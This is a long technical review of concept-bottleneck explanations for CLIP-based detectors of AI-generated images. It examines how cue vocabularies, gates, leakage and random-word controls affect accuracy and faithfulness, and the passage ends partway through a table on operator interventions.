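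Other detectors do depend on processing. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, tested six detectors on two datasets and found that common processing steps strongly affected several leading ones. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, showed in controlled experiments that many detectors of partly edited photographs, including one based on CLIP, depend on a trace that processing leaves across the whole picture.

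Willi and colleagues didn't run such an experiment on their own detector. They trained the main detector on unaltered images, so it could have learned a difference in compression between the real and synthetic files. But they also trained the eight-axis version with random cropping and JPEG compression, and it reached the same mAP (0.92 on SynthCLIC and 0.79 on SynthBuster+). The detector therefore probably doesn't need the compression difference, though recompressing the test images as well would have been a stricter check.

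### Cues without names

A more basic objection is that the relevant properties may have no names. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) studied paintings with the same version of CLIP that Willi and colleagues use. Without using labels, he looked for the two directions in which the embeddings of a mixed collection of human and AI-generated paintings varied most. The two groups largely separated along these directions.

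Asperti then tried to find the visual cause. Converting the paintings to greyscale made little difference, and neither did shrinking them to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarging them again, which removes fine texture. Colour palettes were similar in both groups. He also trained classifiers on random crops. When the crops were 40% as wide as the painting's shorter side, accuracy was 94%, although such a crop covers at most 16% of the picture and loses the artist's framing. At 10%, accuracy fell to chance. He concludes that the signal lies in patterns of intermediate size, but his best statistical description of those patterns explained only part of the separation.

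The crop result shows that CLIP can separate these paintings without any information about framing, but a detector trained on whole images might still use framing. The experiment would be easy to repeat on SynthCLIC. If random crops of a photograph got nearly the same logit as the whole photograph, "clean framing" would be the wrong name for whatever correlates with the score.

Asperti also altered AI-generated paintings by less than 5% of the brightness range, choosing the changes to move the embedding as far as possible. The paintings looked almost the same, but their embeddings moved a long way along the main direction, in one case from −0.11 to 0.28. A large change in a CLIP-based score therefore doesn't require a change that a person could see, let alone name. However, neural networks are generally sensitive to small changes optimised against them, as Asperti acknowledges, and ordinary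 synthetic images may still differ from human ones in quite visible ways.

*Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) offers another explanation, in which CLIP places real images in a compact cluster because it learned from hundreds of millions of them, and most synthetic images fall outside it. A detector could then flag images outside the cluster without needing any specific cue. This may describe the embedding space, but it fits the linear detector poorly, because a linear score measures how far an image lies in one direction, not how far it lies from the cluster's centre. If ProGAN images are outliers in a different direction from Flux images, a detector trained on Flux can rank ProGAN images as more real than real photographs, as happened on CNNSpot.

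### Would a newer encoder give the same cues?

Willi and colleagues got similar results on SynthCLIC with three sizes of OpenAI's CLIP (mAPs between 0.89 and 0.92). Newer encoders may behave differently.

Like Cai and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues looked for the phrases nearest to synthetic images, but they also tested OpenAI's CLIP. In four collections, its nearest phrases were "modern design", "forged", "portrait" and "urban". For MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, the nearest phrase was again "AI generated", except in a collection of Midjourney pictures, where the nearest phrase named Midjourney. Without a clear concept of synthetic images, a detector built on OpenAI's CLIP may have to base its decision on a combination of photographic properties. A detector built on a newer encoder could use the association with "AI generated" directly, and a vocabulary of photographic opposites might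 then miss the detector's main cue.

On the Chameleon benchmark, a linear detector built on OpenAI's CLIP was 60% accurate, and one built on Perception Encoder was 96% accurate. A detector built on DINOv3, which learns from images without text, reached 91%. With a version of DINOv3 trained only on satellite images, the detector recognised 12% of the synthetic images, compared with 90% for the web-trained version. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap to synthetic images in the web data. But the satellite data also lacks ordinary photographs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing synthetic images from that of seeing ordinary ones.

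DINOv3 has no text encoder, so it has no shared space for scoring phrases against images. Its accuracy shows that detection can work well without a link to words, so a list of phrases is less likely to capture everything a detector uses.

Detectors that use different cues have different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them in practice. *CO-SPY* (2025) compares detectors that use semantic features with detectors that use pixel artefacts. The semantic detectors withstand lossy compression but do poorly on new generators and unfamiliar objects, because the styles and objects they learn are specific to the training data. The artefact detectors do better on new generators and unfamiliar objects but poorly under lossy compression. Willi and colleagues found a similar split on CF-Eval. Their linear detector, trained on SynthCLIC, scored 0.87 on latent diffusion models and 0.36 on GANs,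 while a forensic CNN trained on ProGAN scored 0.39 on latent diffusion models and 0.80 on GANs.

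## How does the vocabulary limit what the detector can express?

A concept bottleneck without gates is a linear detector whose direction has to be a combination of its concepts. If the cue directions are v₁ to v_M and their weights w₁ to w_M, the logit of an image with embedding e is

a = w₁(e · v₁) + … + w_M(e · v_M) = e · (w₁v₁ + … + w_M v_M) = e · u

The direction u is a weighted sum of the cue directions, so training can move it anywhere within their span (the set of all such sums) but not outside it.

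When a bottleneck's only cue directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), every weighted sum of them has a third coordinate of zero. If synthetic images differed from real ones only in that coordinate, the bottleneck couldn't separate them, however many images it trained on.

The 168 pairs of opposites span at most 168 of the 768 dimensions of CLIP's shared space, so an ungated bottleneck discards at least 600 dimensions. A random direction would have, on average, 22% of its squared length inside the span. The practical loss could be much smaller, because a useful detector direction isn't random and image embeddings vary much more in some dimensions than in others.

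The limit disappears once the vocabulary has 768 linearly independent concepts, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. These concepts span the whole shared space, so some set of weights on them reproduces any linear detector in that space exactly. TextSpan, with 3,498 descriptions, very probably meets this condition. If so, it would not limit which linear detectors can be expressed, and infinitely many sets of weights would produce the same detector, each with a different explanation.

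Bhalla and colleagues found that the limit disappeared in practice when SpLiCE used about 512 words per image instead of the usual 5 to 20. Their CLIP encoder has 512-dimensional embeddings, and with that many words SpLiCE classified ImageNet pictures as accurately as the original embeddings did (55.2%). A large vocabulary therefore restricts a linear bottleneck only if something else, such as a sparsity penalty, limits the weights. With 30 nonzero weights, u has to lie in the span of 30 concepts, although training can choose which 30.

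No vocabulary can recover information that CLIP loses before the detector applies the concepts. Willi and colleagues point out that CLIP learned its projection into the shared image-text space to match images with text, so the projection may discard visual information that helps detection.

### Gates let in what the words leave out

In the gated concept model, the direction depends on the image:

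a = e · u(e),  u(e) = z₁(e)w₁v₁ + … + z_M(e)w_M v_M

For each image, u(e) still lies in the span of the cue directions. But the gates depend on the whole embedding, including the parts that no cue direction measures, so two images with identical cue scores can get different logits.

Two images could have the embeddings (0.2, 0.93, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.93, −0.3), which differ only in the third number. Both score 0.2 on the first cue. If that cue's gate has the weights (0, 0, 20), it opens with a probability of 0.998 for the first image and 0.002 for the second. With a class weight of 15, the cue then adds 3 to the first image's logit and nothing to the second's, which raises the first image's probability from 50% to 95%. The explanation attributes the difference to the first cue, although both images have the same score on it.

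With enough gates, a model could imitate a linear detector whose direction lies entirely outside the span. All the gates would use that direction, each with a slightly different threshold, so that more of them open as the detector's score rises. In the sweep of the sparsity weight, detection stayed good even when most images had no active concept, which suggests that much of the decision depends on the gates. In a gated model, a poor vocabulary may therefore harm the explanation more than the accuracy.

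*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that this kind of bypass is necessary because real concept sets are typically incomplete, and bottlenecks designed to limit leakage suffer more from the gaps. It proposes encouraging "benign leakage", which restores accuracy while preserving the properties people want from a concept model. The gates in the example aren't benign in this sense, because the explanation doesn't include the information they let in.

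### What the 168 cues lose on SynthCLIC

Willi and colleagues measured the loss using three linear classifiers trained with the same recipe to separate real from synthetic images. The first is their linear detector, the second uses the embedding in the shared space, and the third uses only the 168 cue scores, so it is an ungated bottleneck with a constant added. The last column, calculated from the AUROC, gives the share of real–synthetic pairs in which the real image scores higher.

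| Input to the classifier | AUROC | Change from the row above (95% interval) | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 numbers before the projection | 0.921 | – | 7.9% |
| 768 numbers in the shared space | 0.893 | −0.029 (−0.037 to −0.021) | 10.7% |
| 168 cue scores | 0.834 | −0.059 (−0.075 to −0.043) | 16.6% |

Restricting the classifier to named cues reduces performance about twice as much as the projection does, and the two steps together double the number of wrongly ordered pairs. The cue scores still keep about 79% of the linear detector's advantage over guessing, while using at most 22% of the shared space's dimensions.

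The intervals come from resampling the test photographs 2,000 times, keeping each photograph together with its four synthetic versions. They reflect chance in the choice of photographs but not of cues, so another list of 168 cues might lose more or less. The cue classifier may also perform worse than its span allows. Many cues overlap, so some directions in the span require large weights of opposite sign, which the training recipe penalises.

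Willi and colleagues state that the 79% measures what the vocabulary can predict, not what the detector uses, so it is not the share of the linear detector's decision that the cues explain. The cue classifier is a separate model, trained on the real and synthetic labels, and it could reach the same classifications using different evidence. For example, framing scores could predict the labels well even if the linear detector ignored framing.

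A closer test would be to train the third classifier to predict the linear detector's logit instead of the label, then measure how much of the logit's variation it explains among real images and among synthetic images separately. This would show how much of the logit the named cues can reproduce, though a named cue could still help only because it correlates with something unnamed.

### A missing cue turns up under another name

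Lower accuracy at least shows up in a test. A vocabulary with gaps can also produce a wrong explanation, which is harder to notice.

Suppose a training set has 100 synthetic images (80 portraits and 20 landscapes) and 100 real images (20 portraits and 80 landscapes). In both classes, 90% of the portraits and 10% of the landscapes have a blurred background. The subject is the only useful cue here, because blur adds no information about whether an image is synthetic once the subject is known.

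A detector with concepts for both portraits and blur would give blur a weight of zero. Without the portrait concept, blur becomes a good predictor, because 74 of the 100 images with a blurred background are synthetic (72 portraits and 2 landscapes). The detector therefore gives blur a large weight.

| Image | Predicted probability with both concepts | With blur only |
|---|---|---|
| portrait, blurred background | 80% | 74% |
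| portrait, sharp background | 80% | 26% |
| landscape, blurred background | 20% | 74% |
| landscape, sharp background | 20% | 26% |

Accuracy falls only from 80% to 74%, because blur and subject usually occur together. But blur now appears in the explanation for every image, and the verdict is badly wrong for the few images where they don't occur together.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and for a linear model it has a simple formula:

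reported effect = own effect + (effect of the missing cue × how strongly the two go together)

Blur itself has an effect of 0. A portrait is 60 percentage points more likely to be synthetic than a landscape, and an image with a blurred background is 80 percentage points more likely to be a portrait than an image without one. The reported effect of blur is therefore 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is the difference between 74% and 26%. More training images of the same kind would only make this estimate more precise.

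The explanation in this example is accurate because the detector does use blur. With CLIP, it might not be. The cue score for blur may be higher for portraits, blurred or not, because captions that mention a blurred background often describe portraits. In a gated model, the gate for blur could also open whenever the embedding indicates a portrait. The detector would then be using the subject directly, and the explanation would label it as blur. Adding real photographs of flowers with blurred backgrounds to the dataset would not fix the actual bias.

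### Subject matter in a photographic vocabulary

The 168 opposites are prone to this error because the prompt that produced them discouraged words for objects. If the real images in a dataset contained more street scenes, a concept model with this vocabulary could only express the difference through something like a documentary look. The user would see no entry identifying the dataset's bias in subject matter.

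The pairing in SynthCLIC reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If a generator leaves out a bin at the edge of the picture, the subject matter differs, but the vocabulary's closest term for that difference is probably "clean framing".

With the opposites as its vocabulary, the concept model trained on SynthBuster+ has an mAP of only 0.48 on SynthCLIC, so it probably learned to recognise the RAISE photographs, as the linear detector seems to have done. The vocabulary is a list of photographic cues that can describe the photographs' brightness but not their subject matter, so it can't show which of the two the model used to recognise them.

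Willi and colleagues also trained concept models with TextSpan, which isn't limited to photographic terms, but their published concept profiles all come from the opposites. Comparing profiles from the two vocabularies for the same dataset would be an easy way to look for a bias in subject matter, provided it covers several random seeds.

### Food pictures without food words

Nobody seems to have removed a known cue from a detector's vocabulary and measured the effect, but *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ran a close equivalent in general image classification. It built bottlenecks from common English words and compared three vocabularies on photographs of 101 dishes: one based on the 10,000 most common words, the same one without any word that can describe food, and one made up of only the removed words.

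| Vocabulary | 1 training image per dish | 4 images | 16 images | All (500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common words | 58.6% | 82.5% | 88.9% | 92.8% |
| without food words | 29.7% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| only food words | 50.2% | 81.2% | 87.7% | 92.4% |

Removing the food words lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points with one training image per dish and by 6.5 points, to 86.3%, with all the training images. A model can identify most dishes correctly even when its explanations contain only words unrelated to food, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a vocabulary contains the right words.

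The model converts each dish's concept weights into positive shares that add up to 1, so the direction for a dish has to be a weighted average of concept embeddings. This is much more restrictive than an arbitrary weighted sum. It can cause some loss even with plenty of data, although the model keeps 50 concepts for each dish, probably enough in total to span the shared space.

Missing words matter most when training images are scarce, because a good word brings knowledge from CLIP's own training. The embedding of "sushi" already points towards pictures of sushi, so a single example can show that it should get a high weight. Without that word, the model has to assemble a similar direction from words like "pink", "small" and "wooden", which means estimating many weights. Five hundred photographs can show whether the pink fish or the wooden table is the relevant part, but one photograph can't.

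Other results from He and colleagues support this explanation. They compared their model with LaBo, an earlier bottleneck for which GPT-3 wrote concepts specifically for each dish. With one image per dish, LaBo was 80.6% accurate, their own model 58.6%, and a linear classifier that used no words 57.8%. On this dataset, then, their model's common words barely helped when there was only one image per dish, while descriptions written for each dish raised accuracy by more than 20 points. LaBo's advantage disappeared when the models were trained on all the images, with LaBo scoring 92.4% and their model 92.8%.

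A gap in the vocabulary would hurt a detector most when only a few images from a new generator are available. A phrase describing that generator's typical flaw could then help a great deal. With the thousands of training images in SynthCLIC, a gap would be less visible in the accuracy and might appear only as a misleading explanation.

### More words, or better ones?

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, varied the size of a randomly chosen vocabulary. Their model, EZPC, imitates CLIP's classification by name but compares images and class names through a layer of concepts. With 250 concepts, it chose the same class as CLIP for 69% of images on 100 ImageNet classes. This rose to 89% with 1,000 concepts and 93% with the full 4,751. The gains shrink at about 1,000 concepts, as the span argument predicts for this CLIP encoder,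 whose shared space has 1,024 dimensions.

EZPC gets this close to CLIP partly by changing what its concepts mean. Each concept starts as the embedding of its phrase and is adjusted in training. Without that adjustment, the model was about 1% accurate on the classes used in training. After it, the average cosine similarity between a concept and its own phrase was 0.65. Ozdemir and colleagues also report an average of 0.69 between the original embeddings of two different phrases, so a trained concept is typically no closer to its own phrase than one phrase is to another. They interpret the 0.65 as a controlled refinement that preserves the meaning, but much of that similarity comes from a component that all text embeddings share, so it is weak evidence about meaning. They have better evidence that some names still fit, since the images that scored highest on "large wings" were pictures of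 birds.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, separated the effect of vocabulary size from that of content. They retrained their model using only the concepts that the class names activate most strongly, then using random selections of the same size from the same vocabulary. Because the model bases each decision on just five concepts, a larger vocabulary doesn't stop it from depending on the particular words, whereas it does for an ordinary linear layer.

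| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy with the top-ranked concepts | With a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 500 of 4,751 | 69.3% | 64.7% |
| ImageNet | 2,000 of 4,751 | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 50 of 370 | 38.6% | 10.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 of 370 | 60.2% | 65.5% |

The choice of concepts matters a great deal in a small vocabulary but hardly at all in a large one. On the bird pictures, the random selection even does better than the top-ranked one at 200 concepts. Shi and colleagues link this to coverage, the share of pictures that have at least one of the selected concepts. With 50 concepts, the top-ranked selection covers 45% of the bird pictures and the random selection covers 23%, but with 200 the random selection covers slightly more. A highly ranked concept can add little if it applies to the same pictures as the others. The 168 photographic opposites may have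 the same problem, because many of them contrast clean, polished pictures with flawed ones.

A very large vocabulary can also lack the words a task needs. Shi and colleagues trained another version of their model on general web images, with the 15,000 words and phrases from SpLiCE, and applied it to the birds without further training. It was 36.3% accurate, compared with 62.3% for CLIP. They suggest that the general vocabulary may lack the attributes that distinguish bird species. The version with 370 concepts written for these birds came much closer to CLIP (75.0% against 84.5%), but it had also trained on bird pictures, so the vocabulary alone can't explain the smaller gap.

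The source of the words also seems to matter. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced SpLiCE's caption words with concepts that a language model had generated for earlier bottlenecks, classification accuracy and embedding reconstruction both got significantly worse on CIFAR-100. One plausible reason is that CLIP learned from captions and represents the words in them best. But the generated lists were also smaller, with fewer than 5,000 concepts, which may explain some of the difference.

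Bhalla and colleagues also found that adding the class names to the vocabulary raised ImageNet accuracy significantly, because many of the classes are animals that one or two common words can't describe, such as the red-breasted merganser. But an explanation that a picture shows a merganser because it matches "merganser" is empty. Adding "AI generated" to a detector's vocabulary would create the same problem. It would probably improve detection with the newer encoders that associate this phrase with synthetic images, but users wouldn't learn why an image was flagged.

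### Leaving words out on purpose

A designer may want an incomplete vocabulary. A news agency, for example, wouldn't want a detector to label a photograph synthetic because it shows an explosion, even if explosions were common among the synthetic images in the training set. On this view, leaving out object words is a safeguard, and the accuracy lost came from cues the detector shouldn't have used.

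This works only if the decision depends on the concept scores alone, as it does in an ungated bottleneck. The gated model doesn't meet this condition because its gates use the whole embedding, so a gate can respond to explosions even if the vocabulary has no term for them.

The remaining scores must also not reveal the excluded property. In the portrait example, blur alone identifies the subject correctly 90% of the time. CLIP's embeddings represent subject matter in detail, so 168 scores calculated from them probably reveal a lot about it, even if their names refer only to photographic properties. A designer can check this by training a linear classifier to predict the subject from the cue scores. If it does no better than guessing, the exclusion has worked, at least against linear classifiers.

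An experiment by Bhalla and colleagues shows roughly how complete such an exclusion can be. They set the concepts "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in SpLiCE's description of celebrity portraits, then tried to detect glasses from the remaining words. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69% when they compared the pictures with text and from 88% to 59% with a trained linear classifier, while accuracy on gender fell by only 1 and 4 points, respectively. If half the people in the test wore glasses, guessing would give 50%, so the remaining words still carried some information about glasses, particularly in the text comparison.

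Finally, excluding cues helps only if they would mislead the detector on new images. A vocabulary that leaves out objects also leaves out "a hand with six fingers", which is strong evidence that an image is synthetic. In the concept models of Willi and colleagues, the photographic vocabulary transfers to other collections no better than TextSpan, with mAP averaging 0.57 for each over the six transfers between CNNSpot, SynthBuster+ and SynthCLIC. It should have transferred better if subject matter mostly misled the models and the photographic vocabulary kept it out. However, both models have gates, so this comparison can't show what a strict exclusion would achieve.

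## Would meaningless words work just as well?

Meaningless words often work just as well if accuracy is the only goal. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained bottlenecks on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using vocabularies unrelated to the pictures. One vocabulary consisted of 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "hboxpfschan". Another came from Wikipedia's page on Roman law and included words such as "magistrate" and "emperors". With either vocabulary, a bottleneck made of linear layers classified more than 85% of the pictures correctly, and using relevant phrases instead made almost no difference to accuracy.

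The word contributions in such a model's explanation would still add up exactly to its score, even if "magistrate" added 1.2 to the score for a breed of dog.

### Why nonsense works

In these models, one matrix W_c turns the image embedding h into concept scores, and a second matrix W_f turns those scores into an answer. Together they compute

W_f W_c h = W h

where W is a single matrix. The model is therefore an ordinary linear classifier, and training can choose W_f to make up for whatever W_c happens to be. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

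Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the best detector has the logit 3h₁. The vocabulary consists of two irrelevant words with these scores:

magistrate = 2h₁ + h₂
handle = h₁ − h₂

Adding the two scores gives 3h₁. A bottleneck that weights each word by 1 therefore matches the best detector on every image, and its explanations will be in terms of magistrates and handles. Another pair of words could give the same logits with different weights.

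This works exactly when the concepts span the whole embedding space, but fewer concepts can be enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that the embeddings of real images tend to occupy far fewer dimensions than the space has. They prove that if the embeddings lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random scores are enough to recover each embedding exactly. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with concepts from GPT-3 or from labelled image collections were only marginally better than bottlenecks with the same number of random concepts.

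The 168 cue scores of Willi and colleagues kept about 79% of their linear detector's advantage over guessing on SynthCLIC, a dataset for detecting synthetic images. Some of that may be due to the photographic vocabulary, but any 168 directions in CLIP's space might keep part of the advantage. Training the same classifier on 168 random directions would show how much the vocabulary contributes.

Recovering an embedding takes many concepts, so random words should be less useful when only a few can contribute. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, tested this on the bird photographs of CUB. They counted the concepts needed to cover 95% of the total absolute contributions to a score. When three to five concepts were enough, their model was more accurate with real concepts than with random words, but at ten or more the two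 were about equally accurate. Even the sparse models scored well above chance with random words, so sparsity reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

*Concept Flow Models (2026)* tests another restriction by splitting a decision into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. Random concepts helped less under this restriction, but the model still reached 75% accuracy with them. A detector makes a single yes-or-no decision, so it has little to split.

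### Does a nonlinear layer give the names meaning?

As a simple remedy, Tapli and colleagues train a concept encoder to reproduce the scores that a vision-language model gives each phrase, and put a nonlinear step between the encoder's two linear layers. The step sets negative numbers to zero, so the layers' matrices no longer collapse into one.

With this change, replacing relevant phrases with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 percentage points and made results vary more from run to run. The nonlinear step also lowers accuracy somewhat with relevant phrases, but training the final layer to imitate a linear classifier that uses no concepts (distillation) recovers part of the loss.

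| Concept encoder | Accuracy without distillation | Accuracy with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| linear | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| nonlinear | 82.3% | 85.6% |

The remedy makes accuracy depend on the vocabulary, so a nonsense vocabulary can now fail an accuracy test that it used to pass. But the model still does much better than chance with nonsense words. A drop of 25 points from about 85% leaves it near 60%, while guessing among 100 classes would give 1%.

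The test also doesn't check whether any single name is correct. If someone swapped the labels "fur" and "wheels" after training, accuracy would stay the same but the explanations would be wrong. Relevant phrases may also help because their embeddings point in directions that separate the pictures well, whether or not each score tracks its own phrase. So I think the remedy establishes little beyond the fact that the word list matters. Tapli and colleagues want further checks on whether their distilled models encode label information outside the declared concepts.

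### Information that the names don't describe

Random words are the extreme case of leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines a concept as leaking if its score contains more information about the label than the concept's true presence or absence does.

Suppose 60% of the real images in a balanced dataset have film grain, and 40% of the synthetic ones do. Someone who knew only which images had grain could label 60% of the dataset correctly. If a model's film-grain score alone were enough to label 85% correctly, the score would have to reflect something besides the presence of grain. That could be something harmless, such as the amount of grain, but it could also be a trace of the generator.

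In an early demonstration, Margeloiu and colleagues trained bottlenecks with only one concept each on the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They then compared each bottleneck with a model given the concept's true value.

| Model | Typical error in the arthritis grade, one concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| true concept value | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| concept and grade trained together | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
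| concept trained first, without the grade | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |

When a model learned the concept and the grade together, a single concept predicted the grade almost as well as all ten did. This was far better than the concept's true value would allow, because its unit had learned to encode the grade. Training the concept first mostly prevented this.

The same argument for safety applies only partly to bottlenecks that use CLIP's similarities. CLIP produces the scores without seeing a detector's labels, but the gates learn from those labels.

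Researchers can also measure leakage directly. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, train one classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's concept scores. They start with the concept least related to the answer and add the others one by one. Leakage is the average advantage of the classifier trained on the model's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the amount of extra information in the scores, but they tested their measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to make the estimate.

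Both approaches compare a model with known concepts, but images in detector datasets are rarely labeled for cues such as film grain. Replacing the words with nonsense doesn't require such labels.

### What the gates can carry

In the gated model of Panousis and colleagues, only the similarities depend on the words. The gates, which hold nearly all the learned weights, take the image embedding directly as input.

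Now suppose every similarity were 0.2, whatever the image and the phrase. The logit would be

a = 0.2 (z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M)

This model has no working concepts, but it can still classify images because its gates can open for some images and stay closed for others. If a gate opens only for real photographs, its concept becomes a detector of real photographs, whatever the concept is called.

A real model may come close to this if its similarities vary little. For a concept with a weight of 15 and similarities between 0.20 and 0.24, the phrase can move the concept's contribution only between 3.0 and 3.6, while the gate can move it from 0 to at least 3.0. Cue scores from pairs of opposites can be positive or negative, which should give the words more influence. But if nearly all images score on the same side of zero for a cue, its gate has the same influence as in this example.

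De Santis and colleagues found something similar in a bottleneck without gates. An earlier method had labelled each concept only on images of the bird species it was meant to describe. When random words replaced the concepts, the model came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction. A unit can learn to detect a species whatever word it is named after. Sparsity did not prevent this, and it may do little to prevent it in a gated detector, since the models of Willi and colleagues still had an mAP of 0.84 when almost all their gates were closed.

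The equations show only that the gates could work this way. Whether they do in a trained detector is a question for an experiment.

### A control for detectors

The basic experiment would replace each of the 168 pairs with two random strings, compute the cue directions as before, and retrain the detector with the same sparsity weight and several seeds. Another test would keep the trained gates fixed and shuffle the concepts, so that each gate receives another concept's scores. Shuffling the concepts before training would show nothing, because the model would learn the same weights in a different order.

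| Change | What to retrain | Meaning if mAP barely falls |
|---|---|---|
| random strings, no gates | class weights | other directions in CLIP's space detect about as well |
| random strings, with gates | gates and class weights | the photographic words add little to detection |
| scores shuffled among trained gates | class weights | it hardly matters which concept a gate controls |
| every score set to 1 | gates and class weights | the gates can detect synthetic images alone |

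The pairs of opposites suit this test better than TextSpan does. Several thousand random strings would probably span the shared space, so an ungated model could work just as well with them.

A large fall in mAP would be encouraging evidence about the vocabulary as a whole, but the score for "film grain" might still track something other than film grain.

### Correct birds from incorrect concepts

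Panousis and Marcos first checked individual concepts by comparing CLIP's raw similarities with the human annotations of the CUB birds. The AUROC was 0.54 with one encoder and 0.57 with a larger one, barely better than chance. A predictor trained on the annotations reached 0.88 and 0.86.

Yet gated models built on CLIP's near-random scores identified 59% to 83% of the birds correctly, depending on the encoder and the type of gate. Only 15% to 20% of their active concepts were present in the picture, compared with about 10% for attributes chosen at random. For a picture of a cactus wren, the most accurate model selected 27 attributes, two of which the annotators had marked.

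In the study, learned gates were more than twice as accurate as keeping the 16 attributes with the highest CLIP scores (76% against 34%), but they didn't select a larger share of correct attributes (18% against 19%). The gates may have carried information about the species that the names don't describe, or picked out similarities that separate species well but have the wrong names, and either would make the explanation misleading.

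Panousis and Marcos propose a single measure, Clarity, that penalises such models. It is the harmonic mean of three shares:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

Clarity is the harmonic mean of S, the share of concepts that are inactive; P, the share of active concepts that are correct (the precision); and A, the accuracy. It stays low if any of the three is low. The gated model with 76% accuracy has S = 0.96 and P = 0.18, which gives a Clarity of 0.38, while the ordinary average would be 0.63.

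The measure is less strict about long explanations. A model with 314 active concepts out of 4,505 would have S = 0.93, which is close to the maximum.

Panousis and Marcos recruited 50 people to test whether Clarity matches human judgement. Each person saw 30 images with the concepts a model had used, and rated how likely the model was to be right, from −2 (almost surely wrong) to 2 (almost surely right). A model's average rating was its trust score. Across models, trust scores correlated with Clarity at 0.97, with precision at 0.94 and with accuracy at −0.47.

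These correlations rest on only eight models, far too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. The models also fall into two groups. Those with trained attribute predictors had an average trust score of 0.79 and a Clarity of 0.56, while those that relied on CLIP had −0.03 and 0.25. Any measure that separates the two groups would correlate strongly with trust. The study does suggest that people notice when concepts don't fit a picture. It provides less evidence about whether their trust was justified, since a model can list plausible concepts and still give a wrong answer.

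### Concepts scored from context

One reason for the poor precision is concept hallucination, in which a model infers a concept from its usual context although the concept is absent. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) measured this with object parts in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. For each part, they compared images of a class that normally has it, some showing the part and some not, with images of a class that never has it.

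| Images | CLIP score, part present | Same class, part absent | Other class, part absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| monuments (MonumAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| everyday objects (ImageNet) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

CLIP's scores depended strongly on the class and hardly at all on whether the part was present. In 40% to 50% of within-class comparisons, the images without the part had the higher average score.

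A photographic cue such as film grain covers the whole picture, so the results for beaks and columns may not apply to it. If those results do apply, CLIP might give a high score for "instant-film texture" to any picture with 1970s furniture, even if the picture itself is smooth.

Better word lists won't necessarily prevent such errors. Debole and colleagues gave three types of bottleneck the vocabularies that human annotators had used, so the words were suitable. The concept labels from vision-language models could still differ considerably from the annotators', and models often gave correct answers using poor concepts.

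### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a model can learn the right concepts from labels that contain mistakes, as long as the mistakes are unrelated to the image embedding. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many training images. But if a labelling model marks "boat" in every image that contains water, the mistakes don't cancel out, and the unit named "boat" learns to detect water.

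They tested this on drawings of simple objects in 36 classes, each defined by shape, colour and texture. After training each bottleneck, they replaced its final layer with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. If each score measures the concept it is named after, this rule should classify the drawings correctly.

| Training of the concept layer | Accuracy with the learned final layer | Accuracy with the correct rule |
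|---|---|---|
| correct labels, 25% of them randomly changed | 100% | 98% |
| correct labels, but on abstract patterns | 100% | 21% |
| labels from CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text | 100% | 4% |

The learned final layer hid every failure, because it could adapt to whatever the concept scores contained. Geometric drawings differ greatly from the photographs CLIP and Grounding DINO were trained on, so the failures may be milder on ordinary pictures.

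Schmalwasser and colleagues also measure how strongly the labelling mistakes correlate with the embedding, and suggest using this correlation to choose between labelling models. This criterion slightly favours Grounding DINO, which has a lower correlation (0.142) than CLIP (0.152), but Grounding DINO did far worse with the correct rule. The correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to how badly the names will fail.

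Their replacement test would be hard to repeat on a detector of synthetic images, because there is no correct rule to put in place of the learned one. A red striped square is red, striped and square by definition, but no combination of grain, framing and saturation defines a synthetic image.

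## Can a person control the detector through its concepts?

Anyone can change a concept model's output, because the logit is a sum and every term in it can be edited. Control also requires that the edit have its intended effect. If an operator deletes "clean framing" to stop the detector from responding to framing, the detector may still respond to it.

### Four operations

In the gated model, each concept adds its score s times its gate z times its class weight w to the logit. An operator can intervene in four ways:

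| Operation | Images affected | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| correct the score from s to s′ | one | (s′ − s)zw |
| close an open gate | one | −sw |
| change the class weight from w to w′ | all with that gate open | sz(w′ − w) |
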